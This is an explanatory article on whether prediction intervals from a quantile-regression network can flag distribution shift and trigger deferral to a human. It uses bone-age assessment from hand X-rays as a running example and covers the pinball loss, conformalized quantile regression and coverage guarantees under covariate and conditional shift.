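# Can prediction intervals from a single quantile-regression network flag distribution shift for deferral?

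## Prediction intervals, distribution shift and the decision to defer

A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain an unknown outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Many machine-learning models that estimate a number also output such an interval, and engineers often treat its width as a measure of the model's uncertainty. This suggests a simple safety rule of withholding the answer and passing the case to a person when the interval is wide. The rule takes little computation, since one neural network can output both bounds in a single pass. Its value depends on whether the interval widens for cases unlike those in the training data.

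Doctors who treat growth disorders estimate a child's bone age, or skeletal maturity, from a hand X-ray, usually by comparing it with an atlas of reference images. Software now does this routinely. Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, describe one such program, BoneXpert, which was then running in more than 200 hospitals. If a model of this kind returns a 90% prediction interval of 9 years 2 months to 11 years 0 months, the system must either report that interval or refer the image for manual reading. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, use this choice to motivate their work on models that can abstain.

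Let x be the radiograph, y the true bone age, and L(x) and U(x) the lower and upper bounds of the interval. The interval width is U(x) − L(x), which is 22 months here. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and a 90% interval should have 90% coverage. (Research on abstaining models often uses "coverage" for the share of inputs a model answers. The unambiguous term for that is the acceptance rate, and the share it doesn't answer is the deferral rate.) Statisticians call coverage averaged over all inputs marginal coverage. A model could reach 90% marginal coverage with 98% coverage among toddlers and 82% among an equal number of adolescents. Conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage among cases with the same input, is a much stronger property.

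A quantile network estimates conditional quantiles and uses them as the bounds of its prediction interval. For a 90% interval, the lower bound estimates the value below which 5% of outcomes fall among cases with the same input, and the upper bound estimates the value below which 95% fall. Training minimizes the pinball loss, whose expected value is lowest when the output equals the chosen quantile. The interval's width varies from one radiograph to the next, so it is a candidate for flagging distribution shift.

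### Exchangeability

Guarantees about coverage usually rest on exchangeability, the assumption that a sequence of cases is equally likely to appear in any order. With Z standing for an input and its outcome together, the condition is

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \sigma,$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that this is weaker than independence. If a hospital draws radiographs at random from its archive without putting them back, the draws are exchangeable, although each one changes what is left.

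Under exchangeability, a new case's error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks when it is pooled with the errors on n held-out calibration cases. A margin that covers 90% of the calibration errors, with a small correction for sample size, will therefore cover the new error with probability at least 90%, however poor the model is. Setting the margin this way is called conformal calibration, and conformalized quantile regression (CQR) applies it to the interval of a quantile model. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) describes the simplest version of conformal calibration alongside quantile regression. In this version, every prediction gets the same margin. The intervals can have perfect coverage and still be useless for choosing which cases to refer, because they are all equally wide.

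If the new radiograph comes from another hospital, with different patients or equipment, its error may not be equally likely to take any rank, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Three kinds of shift

The training and calibration data come from the source distribution, and the data seen in deployment come from the target distribution. The two can differ in several ways, only some of which can affect the width of the prediction intervals.

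Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose the model was trained at a hospital that mostly sees children aged 8 to 12, and an endocrine clinic with many patients under four then adopts it. The mix of images changes, but the correct reading of any given image does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

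A covariate shift can change a model's average error even when the model has no new fault. *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders* (Skaf, Fardipour and colleagues, 2026) tested Deeplasia, an open-source system, on children with hormonal and genetic disorders. Deeplasia's mean absolute error was 3.8 months for children under four and 6.8 months for those between eight and twelve. A clinic with a larger share of children under four would therefore get a lower average error from the same network.

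Conditional shift, also called concept shift, is a change in the relation between input and outcome, which can occur even when the inputs look familiar. In bone age assessment, it happens when a hospital changes its reading standard. *Bone age assessment* (Tewattanarat, Chaisiwamongkol and colleagues, 2026) shows one girl's radiograph that matches the 11-year plate in the Greulich-Pyle atlas but scores 10 years 9 months under the Tanner-Whitehouse 3 method. Over about 1,700 radiographs, the two methods differed by half a month on average, but the gap grew in older adolescents. The Tanner-Whitehouse scale stops at 15 years for girls and 16.5 for boys, while the atlas runs to 19. *dashi* (2026), a software library for detecting shifts in datasets, cites another medical example, the change in the criteria that define sepsis.

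Interval width depends only on the image. If the reading standard changes but the images do not, the network outputs the same widths as before, so no threshold on width can detect a pure conditional shift.

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs in a region where the source distribution has no data. The previous version of BoneXpert did not go below a bone age of roughly two years, so a model with that training range would be extrapolating on a newborn's radiograph. Chen and Xia (2026) give the formal reason for treating extrapolation separately in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A probability distribution determines the relation between input and outcome only where it places some probability. Outside that region the source relation is arbitrary, because any rule for reading newborns' hands is equally consistent with a distribution that contains no newborns. The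 source distribution therefore cannot show whether the relation stayed the same there, and any answer has to come from an assumption, such as smoothness, or from new data.

Covariate shift and extrapolation overlap in practice, since a new clinic may bring more toddlers as well as newborns, who were absent from the training data. Unfamiliar inputs also do not always produce large errors, as results from two small groups show. Deeplasia was trained on a general set of children's hand X-rays, in which rare storage diseases were presumably scarce or absent. Skaf and colleagues found that its average error was 3.9 months on 24 X-rays of children with one such disease, mucopolysaccharidosis III, and 9.5 months on 19 X-rays of children with the closely related type II.

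### Noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The noise in bone age is considerable. Specialists in Tewattanarat and colleagues' study differed by about six and a half months on average when they read the same image with the same atlas. Adding more radiographs to a training set of single readings does not remove this scatter.

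Two of the largest errors in the Deeplasia study show the difference between unreliable reference readings and a failing model. In a child with precocious puberty, one human reader put the bone age at 156 months and another at 39, while the model estimated 155. The model's estimate was almost five years from the readers' average, but that error came mostly from the readings. In a child with mucopolysaccharidosis I, five readers gave between 66 and 96 months and the model gave 45.5, below all of them. This error looks much more like a model failing on unfamiliar input, which a shift flag should catch.

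Interval width is, by construction, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcomes. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the gap between an upper and a lower quantile and builds a separate signal for epistemic uncertainty. Gustafsson and colleagues likewise class quantile regression as capturing aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. Where training data are plentiful, the best possible quantile outputs describe the spread of outcomes, so a well-trained network gives wider intervals where readers disagree more. The pinball loss does not constrain the width where there are no training data, so the interval may grow or shrink there depending on how the network extrapolates.

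*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual account of the distinction between the two contains contradictions, and proposes a replacement. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes a more specific objection, using a small example to refute the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and all training data are at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit, which was set by a fair coin and has no influence at 0. Even a million more observations at 0 would not reduce the uncertainty about the label at 1, though a single observation at 1 would remove it.

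Young's example also applies in the hospital. More radiographs of ten-year-olds may not help a model with newborns. A bigger training set from the same source therefore does not solve the problem of extrapolation, but data from the new setting can. For *digiBONE*, a bone-age tool for Indian children, further training on images from the same population gave lower errors than the base model. It is therefore useful for a flag to distinguish two kinds of radiograph. Some have wide intervals, but a second expert would be no surer about them than the first. Others are unfamiliar to the model but would be easy for a person who has seen the condition before.

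### The width-threshold rule

The deferral rule compares the width with a fixed threshold τ:

$$\text{answer if } U(x)-L(x)\le\tau, \qquad \text{otherwise defer.}$$

Engineers choose τ on held-out source data. They might take several thousand radiographs and set τ at the 95th percentile of their interval widths, say 30 months. The system will then defer about 5% of cases like those, but this choice does not limit the error on accepted cases or fix the deferral rate at a new hospital.

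Coverage of 90% over all inputs does not guarantee 90% coverage over the inputs that the system answers. Suppose that the intervals for 100 of 1,000 radiographs miss the true value, and that only 5 of those misses are among the 200 widest intervals. If the system defers those 200 radiographs, 95 misses remain among the 800 it answers, and coverage drops from 90% to about 88%. This assumption is realistic because a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value, and Rubi and Katz found fewer misses among wide intervals on standard tabular datasets.

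A system can also defer on other grounds. BoneXpert rejects a bone if its shape and density fall outside the expected range, or if its apparent age is too far from that of the other bones, and it rejects the whole image if fewer than eight bones remain. Martin and colleagues report that, of about 14,000 radiographs from the Radiological Society of North America, BoneXpert rejected 59 (0.4%) for this last reason, typically ones with abnormal anatomy, a wrong pose or poor quality. These checks examine the input directly, whereas the width-threshold rule relies on the interval to reveal the same problems.

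### Three questions about width

Claims that intervals "work under shift" can refer to any of three properties:

- **Containment:** does the interval still contain the outcome as often as it should?
- **Ranking:** do cases with wider intervals have larger errors?
- **Response:** does width rise on unfamiliar inputs?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. On source data, a model's intervals are 12 months wide for easy radiographs and 28 months wide for hard ones. The estimate is the midpoint of the interval, so the interval misses the true value when the error exceeds half the width. Cases are deferred when the interval is wider than 30 months. Three new clinics, all with unfamiliar equipment, each send one easy and one hard radiograph.

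| Clinic | Widths (months) | Errors (months) | Contains the outcome? | Ranks the errors? | Width rises? | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 28 | 8 and 20 | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| B | 36 and 44 | 30 and 25 | No | No | Yes | Both |
| C | 12 and 28 | 5 and 3 | Yes | No | No | Neither |

Clinic A is the dangerous one because both intervals miss and the system answers both cases, yet a study that measured only the correlation between width and error would report a good result. At clinic B both intervals miss and their widths are in the wrong order, but the deferral rule works because it sends both radiographs to a person. A study that measured only coverage would count B as a failure. At clinic C the intervals don't widen in response to the new equipment, but this causes no harm because the model happens to be accurate on those images.

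Response bears most directly on flagging shift, and its size matters as well as its direction. If the widths at clinic A had risen from 12 and 28 months to 20 and 29, they would have responded to the shift, but the system would still have deferred nothing. Ranking matters instead for sending the hardest of the familiar cases to a person, and containment matters to whoever relies on a range the system has released.

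### One case or a whole stream

Deferral is a decision about a single input, made before anyone knows the outcome. Detecting a change in the whole stream of inputs is a different statistical problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat both as tests of exchangeability. The test for one new value computes the share of all values, including the new one, that are at least as large as it. If a radiograph's prediction interval is the widest of 1,000, that share is 0.001, which is strong evidence that something is unusual. The test for a stream compares two samples, for instance by the difference in their means.

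A test of single images and a test of the average interval width can each miss changes that the other detects. Suppose interval widths on the source data have a standard deviation of 8 months, and every width rises by 2 months at a new hospital. Hardly any single radiograph would look unusual, but the average over 500 radiographs has a standard error of about 0.36 months, so the rise would be clear. One newborn among 500 schoolchildren would leave the average almost unchanged, and only a test of that image would have a chance of catching it. A flagged case goes to a radiologist, but if the whole stream has changed, the model should be recalibrated, retrained or taken out of use.

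A stream can also reveal conditional shift if true outcomes arrive later. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed models, tests the exchangeability of inputs and outcomes together, so a run of surprising outcomes is evidence of shift even when the inputs look ordinary. For bone age, getting those outcomes means someone has to keep reading a sample of the accepted radiographs by hand.

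## Why the pinball loss gives calibrated intervals on familiar data

A width-based deferral rule depends on the network's two bounds, both learned with the pinball loss. For cases like the training data, statisticians can prove where the best bounds lie, how far the learned bounds can be from them when data are limited, and how to correct the error.

### The pinball loss

Let q be the quantile level, for instance 0.95 for the upper bound of a 90% interval. Let y be the outcome and ŷ the prediction. The pinball loss is

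$$\ell_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge \hat y,\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.95, the pinball loss adds 0.95 for each month the prediction is below the outcome and 0.05 for each month it is above. The average loss is therefore lowest for a high prediction that few outcomes exceed.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz derive exactly how high. Fix one input, and let F(ŷ) be the probability that the outcome is at most ŷ. The expected loss has one part for outcomes below the prediction and one for outcomes above it:

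$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_q]=(1-q)\int_{-\infty}^{\hat y}(\hat y-y)\,dF(y)+q\int_{\hat y}^{\infty}(y-\hat y)\,dF(y).$$

Now raise ŷ slightly. Outcomes below it, which have probability F(ŷ), become more expensive at the rate 1 − q. Outcomes above it, which have probability 1 − F(ŷ), become cheaper at the rate q. The derivative is the difference:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_q]}{d\hat y}=(1-q)F(\hat y)-q\,(1-F(\hat y))=F(\hat y)-q.$$

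The derivative is negative while the share of outcomes below the prediction is less than q, so raising the prediction lowers the expected loss until that share reaches q. Raising it further increases the loss. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the conditional q-quantile, where F(ŷ) = q.

Suppose five specialists read the same radiograph as 108, 112, 115, 120 and 130 months, and the level is 0.9.

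| Prediction (months) | Total shortfall | Total overshoot | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 45 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 112 | 29 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 115 | 20 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 10 | 25 | 2.3 |
| 130 | 0 | 65 | 1.3 |
| 135 | 0 | 90 | 1.8 |

When the prediction is between 120 and 130 months, four of the five readings lie below it. The derivative of the average loss is then 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so raising the prediction from 120 to 130 lowers the loss by 1.0. Above 130, all five readings lie below the prediction, and the derivative is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the loss rises. The best prediction is 130, the highest of the five readings.

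Most datasets have one reading per image, so a network cannot estimate each image's quantiles separately. It minimizes the average loss over all training cases, and its shared parameters pool information from images with similar features. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing that average gives the conditional quantile at every input the source distribution produces.

Even a crude network can place the right overall share of its training outcomes below its predictions. The output layer normally includes a constant term, and the derivative of the average pinball loss with respect to that constant is the share of training outcomes below the predictions, minus the target level q. This derivative is zero at the minimum, apart from ties, so an upper bound trained at level 0.95 has about 95% of the training outcomes below it. This argument does not guarantee the same share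 for new cases from the same source.

### Two bounds from one network

In the simplest design, both bounds share the hidden layers, and the last layer has one output for each. Training minimizes the sum of the pinball losses at levels 0.05 and 0.95. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) used this design in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* because it takes less computation than two separate networks.

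In simultaneous quantile regression (SQR), Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz instead make the quantile level an extra input. For each training case in each batch, the program draws a new random level between 0 and 1 and applies the pinball loss at that level. The trained network can estimate any quantile. For a 95% interval, the user evaluates it at 0.025 and 0.975 and takes the difference between the two outputs as the width.

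SQR was tested on eight regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 20 random seeds for each. On average, its 95% intervals contained between 92% and 95% of the test outcomes, depending on the dataset. SQR also gave the narrowest well-calibrated intervals overall. These averages exclude every model whose coverage on validation data was outside 92.5% to 97.5%, a selection step that favours good coverage. Even so, average coverage was below the 95% target on seven of the eight datasets.

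The two-output design did better than SQR in a later comparison. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on 12 datasets with a 90% coverage target. The two-output network came within 2.5 percentage points of the target on all 12, and SQR with the central interval did so on nine. The average gap was 1.45 points for the two-output network and 2.50 for SQR. Pouplin and colleagues attribute the difference to SQR having to learn every quantile, which is harder than learning the two that an interval needs. A deferral system that uses a single interval has little reason to learn the rest.

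Both designs usually leave equal probability in the two tails, which makes intervals wider than necessary when the noise is skewed. In one simulation with skewed noise and an 80% coverage target, Pouplin and colleagues measured an average width of 1.61 for ordinary quantile regression and 1.50 for a loss that learns the interval directly. A wide interval can therefore reflect the shape of the noise as well as its size.

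### When the bounds cross

The pinball loss doesn't prevent the lower bound from exceeding the upper one. This reversal, called quantile crossing, is a problem for deferral because it gives the interval a negative width, so the rule "answer if the width is at most 30 months" would accept it.

The two predicted quantiles should rarely cross when their levels are far apart. Romano and colleagues expected few crossings between the 5% and 95% quantiles and found few in their experiments. Removing those crossings afterwards still shortened the average interval of their plain quantile network from 1.49 to 1.41 times the average size of the outcome, with about the same coverage.

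The simplest remedy for crossed bounds is to sort the two outputs. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) shows that sorting never increases the combined error of the two bounds. If the true quantiles are 100 and 120 months and the network outputs 118 and 104, sorting reduces the combined error from 34 months to 6.

Other remedies change the network or its training:

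- **Positive gaps.** Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, have the network output an average and the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. With two quantiles, the bounds are the average minus and plus half the gap. The last step passes each gap through a function that is always above zero. They advise against the common ReLU function here, since it can return a gap of exactly zero.
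- **A penalty.** An SQR network crosses where its output falls as the level rises. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz proposed a term that penalizes such a fall, which reduces crossing, as *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) recounts. They also found far fewer crossings when they trained all levels jointly.
- **Positive weights.** *Generative Quantile Regression with Variability Penalty* (2023) feeds the quantile level through a part of the network with only positive weights, so the output can never fall as the level rises.

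These methods put the bounds in the right order, but the distance between them can still be wrong.

### Why coverage falls short on new cases

Minimizing the pinball loss over the five readings of one radiograph put the 90% bound at the highest reading, 130 months. If a sixth specialist's reading is exchangeable with those five, it has a one in six chance of being the highest, so a bound set this way covers a new reading only about 83% of the time instead of 90%.

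More data help, but a model with many parameters uses them up. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that quantile regression under-covers even under favourable conditions. In their setting the outcome is a linear function of d normally distributed inputs, plus noise that does not depend on the inputs. The model is also linear, so it can represent the true quantile exactly, and there are many more training cases n than inputs. As n and d grow together at a small fixed ratio, the coverage of an upper quantile at level q approaches

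$$q-\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\frac{d}{n}$$

plus a correction that is negligible when d/n is small. This holds for any noise distribution with a smooth density. With q = 0.9 and ten training cases per input, the bound covers about 86% of outcomes.

That result is for a one-sided bound, but an interval can miss on either side. For a 90% interval, the formula gives a miss rate of about 9.5% at each end instead of the intended 5%, so coverage is about 81%.

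The main cause is error in the estimated coefficients, which makes the bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. These errors do not cancel in the upper tail, because fewer outcomes lie just above the true quantile than just below it, so lowering the bound loses more coverage than raising it by the same amount gains. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 8 months, and the bound is 4 months too high for half the radiographs and 4 months too low for the rest. Coverage is then 96.3% in the first half and 78.3% in the second, an average of 87.3%.

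*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) simulates the same kind of linear model with 300 training cases and a 90% bound. Coverage was visibly below 90% with 15 or 30 inputs. With 90 inputs, the bound missed more than 20% of cases, rather than the intended 10%, in line with the 22% that Bai and colleagues' formula predicts.

When a linear model has more parameters than training cases, it can fit every training outcome exactly. Bai and colleagues show that, for symmetric noise, gradient descent on the pinball loss then leads to a bound with about 50% coverage, whatever the chosen level. The limit is the same function for every level, so an interval with both bounds trained this way would have zero width everywhere.

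Neural networks fall between these cases. Bai and colleagues used six real datasets to train linear models and two networks, with different numbers of units per hidden layer, to output a one-sided 90% bound.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | Linear model | Network, 64 units | Network, 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
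| Bike sharing | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 139 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |

The larger network did worse on every dataset, which suggests overfitting. When Bai and colleagues trained only its last layer and left the other layers at their starting values, coverage returned to 88–90%.

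Such large shortfalls are avoidable. Romano and colleagues used 11 datasets, including all six of these, and their plain quantile network's 90% intervals covered 88.5% of outcomes on average. They used 64 hidden units, dropout for regularization, and cross-validation to decide when to stop training. Pouplin and colleagues, who also came close to their target, chose their settings by grid search. Tuning probably explains much of the difference, but it doesn't guarantee good coverage. Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz in which coverage ranged from the 95% target to well below 50%, depending on the settings.

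### Conformalized quantile regression

CQR, which Romano and colleagues introduced, measures the shortfall on held-out cases and moves both bounds to correct it. α is the permitted miss rate, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval.

1. Split the source data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the quantile network on the training set only, which gives the bounds L(x) and U(x).
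3. Compute a score for each calibration case, $E_i=\max\{L(x_i)-y_i,\; y_i-U(x_i)\}$.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the margin m, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, output the interval from L(x) − m to U(x) + m.

The score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. If the outcome is inside the interval, the score is minus the distance to the nearer bound. For a radiograph with an interval of 96 to 118 months, a true bone age of 123 months gives a score of 5, and a true bone age of 115 months gives −3.

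Suppose ten calibration radiographs give these scores, in months:

−9, −7, −6, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3, 5.

Three scores are positive, so the network's own intervals contained only seven of the ten outcomes. For a 90% target, k is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the margin is the tenth-smallest score, 5 months. An interval of 9 years 2 months to 11 years 0 months becomes 8 years 9 months to 11 years 5 months. If most scores had been well below zero, the margin could have been negative, which would have narrowed the intervals.

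With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n and the margin is infinite, because so few cases cannot support a 90% guarantee.

### Proof of the guarantee

Let $E_{n+1}$ be the score of the new case, which we can't compute until we know the true outcome. The new interval contains the outcome when L(x) − m ≤ y ≤ U(x) + m, or equivalently, when L(x) − y ≤ m and y − U(x) ≤ m. Together, these two conditions mean that $E_{n+1}\le m$, so we need to find the probability of that event.

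The training set alone determines the network, so the same fixed formula scores the n calibration cases and the new case. If these n + 1 cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. With no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

The margin is the k-th smallest calibration score, so the new score is at most m exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. Hence

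$$P(y\in C(x))=P(E_{n+1}\le m)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where C(x) is the calibrated interval. Ties can only raise this probability. Without them, rounding adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the target. In the example with ten scores, coverage is 10/11, or about 91%.

The proof does not require the network to be accurate, but it fails if scores from a new hospital tend to rank near the top. Weighting the calibration scores can correct for this under some covariate shifts.

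The 91% is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a hospital has only one. If the ten cases are independent draws, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten scores fall below the 80th percentile of the score distribution. The calibrated intervals would then cover less than 80% of new cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage typically varies by about one percentage point.

In Romano and colleagues' experiments, calibration raised the network's average coverage from 88.5% to 90.05%. The average interval length fell from 1.49 to 1.40, although the calibrated network had trained on half as much data. Romano and colleagues suggest that calibration narrowed intervals that were too wide, and that tuning the quantile levels also helped. Conformal calibration that put the same margin around a single predicted value in every case gave intervals with an average length of 2.16.

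Holding out data from a small dataset leaves little for training. Gibbs and colleagues avoid the split for linear quantile regression by estimating coverage with each training case left out in turn. They compute all these estimates in the time of a single fit, then use them to adjust the quantile level or shift the bound. In their simulations, adjusting the level alone restored coverage up to one input variable per ten training cases. Beyond that, the model also needed regularization.

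### What calibration does to the width

CQR moves both ends of every interval outward by the same margin m, which adds 2m to the width. With a margin of 5 months, widths of 12 and 28 months become 22 and 38, and the order of the cases stays the same. If an engineer sets the deferral threshold at the 95th percentile of the widths, the threshold also rises by 10 months and the system defers the same radiographs. Calibration can therefore correct coverage on source data without making the width better or worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

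*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2024) criticizes the uniform margin because a quantile network can be less accurate for some inputs than for others. Its example is a demographic group that has few members in a medical study and whose outcomes vary little. The group's intervals should therefore be narrow, but the estimated bounds may be far off because the data are scarce.

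An earlier variant of CQR makes the margin proportional to the original width. This gives the group a smaller correction than others, when it may need a larger one. Because the variant multiplies all widths by the same factor, it normally leaves their ranking unchanged, as the uniform margin does. Rossellini and colleagues scale the margin by an estimate of the error in the quantiles, for instance from the disagreement among models trained on resampled data. This adds information that the width of a single network's interval does not contain.

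### No useful guarantee for each input

The CQR guarantee is for marginal coverage only, while a doctor with one patient in the room would prefer conditional coverage.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. If the inputs are continuous, so that no exact value has positive probability, a method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every distribution must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because the training data almost never contain the exact input in question. Nearby cases are little help unless outcomes change smoothly with the input, and a guarantee for every distribution has to allow for a sudden jump at that point.

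In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version of the result for continuous inputs, such a method must include every conceivable outcome in its interval with probability at least 90%, whatever the input. For example, the interval for a ten-year-old would have to include a bone age of 1,000 months at least nine times out of ten.

Requiring only 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients does not help much. A method could meet this requirement with 99% marginal coverage, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 10%. But 99% intervals can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the requirement applies to every possible group. Guarantees are more practical for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who are close in some measured respect. For example, a hospital could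 calibrate separately for each age band.

Under some assumptions about the data, CQR can come close to conditional coverage. Isaev and colleagues assume that the density of outcomes has an upper limit and does not vanish near the true quantiles. They then show that the gap between conditional coverage and the target, averaged over inputs, is at most four times the density limit times the average error of the estimated quantiles, plus a calibration term that shrinks as n grows.

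The calibration term is about 5 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases at 95% confidence. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 8 months and each estimated quantile is off by one month on average, the first term adds 20 points. The bound is too loose to certify a particular model, but it shows that accurate quantiles lead to nearly correct conditional coverage on average over the source distribution. Inputs that the source distribution never produces have no weight in that average, so a model trained only on older children could have any coverage on newborns without violating the bound.

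## What can be proved when the inputs change

Conformalized quantile regression guarantees 90% coverage on average over inputs from the source distribution. The same intervals can have a different average coverage at a hospital with different patients.

### Coverage as an average over inputs

Let c(x) be the conditional coverage at input x, and let P and Q be the source and target distributions of inputs. Marginal coverage is the average of c:

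$$\text{source coverage}=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[c(X)],\qquad \text{target coverage}=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[c(X)].$$

Under covariate shift, c is the same function in both averages, and only the mix of inputs changes.

Suppose 90% of source radiographs come from schoolchildren, for whom the intervals have 95% coverage, and 10% come from children under four, for whom coverage is 45%. Average coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the model meets its target. At a clinic where 80% of patients are under four, coverage is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55, although no interval has changed. A clinic that treated only schoolchildren would get 95% coverage.

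The density ratio w(x) measures how much more likely an input is under the target distribution than under the source. It is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the under-fours and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for the schoolchildren. If the ratio never exceeds B, the target miss rate is at most B times the source miss rate. Here that limit is 80%, while the actual target miss rate is 45%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes a conservative method that applies this inequality directly by calibrating for a source miss rate of α/B, which is 1.25% in this example. The resulting intervals are usually much wider than necessary for the target population.

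Correct coverage at every input and correct coverage under every covariate shift are the same requirement. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *SpeedCP*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha))\big]=0\quad\text{for every function } f,$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the interval contains the outcome and zero otherwise. Any non-negative f with an average of one is the density ratio of some possible target, so the equation requires 90% coverage for all such targets at once. Since no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution, none can usefully guarantee coverage under every covariate shift either.

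Following earlier work by Gibbs and others, Liu and colleagues restrict f to a chosen class of functions. If f can depend only on a child's age band, the requirement becomes 90% coverage within each band. That guarantees coverage at a clinic whose patients differ from the source only in how many fall in each band, but not at one with unusual patients within a band.

### When the quantiles are exact

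If both bounds equal the true conditional quantiles, c(x) is 90% at every input, so its average is also 90% under any target distribution. Isaev and colleagues note that covariate shift leaves the true quantiles unchanged. The correct interval for a given radiograph is therefore the same at both hospitals, and a perfect quantile model keeps its 90% coverage under covariate shift alone.

The average width can still move in either direction. If intervals are 12 months wide for easy radiographs and 28 months wide for hard ones, the average is 20 months with equal numbers of each, 13.6 months at a clinic with 90% easy cases, and 26.4 months at one with 90% hard cases. Coverage is 90% for all three mixes, so a change in average width doesn't show that the intervals have become unreliable.

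Covariate shift lowers coverage when it moves cases towards inputs where the fitted quantiles are poor. Isaev and colleagues prove a bound for average errors, and a similar bound holds at any single input. Coverage there differs from its target by at most the density limit times the sum of two terms: the combined error of the two fitted quantiles and twice the size of the conformal margin.

Source data can limit these errors only on average over source inputs. If the density ratio can reach 8, meaning that some inputs may be eight times as common at the new hospital as at the old one, an average error of one month at the old hospital could become eight months at the new one.

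CQR has an advantage here over conformal methods that put the same margin around a single predicted value. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) separates the error in conditional coverage into three parts. One comes from estimating the scores, one from having few calibration cases, and one from using the same margin for inputs that need different margins. With exact quantiles, the CQR score is zero or less with 90% probability at every input, so a margin of zero is right everywhere and the third part is zero. Even around a perfect point prediction, a uniform margin is too wide for easy radiographs and too narrow for hard ones, so a shift towards hard cases lowers its coverage however much data the hospital collected.

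### Conditional shift with unchanged inputs

A pure conditional shift leaves every interval width unchanged, because the width depends only on the input. Any statistical test on a stream of widths therefore raises an alarm exactly as often as it did before the shift, no matter how many cases it includes.

Coverage can fall sharply without any change in interval width. For example, if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 8 months, exact 90% intervals extend 13.2 months on either side of the centre. If a new reading standard then raises every bone age by 12 months, coverage drops to about 56%, but every interval is still 26.3 months wide.

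Measured data can come close to this case. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes an air-quality sensor calibrated before December and then used through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fall outside the range seen before December. But winter conditions and sensor ageing change how the sensor's signals relate to the carbon monoxide level.

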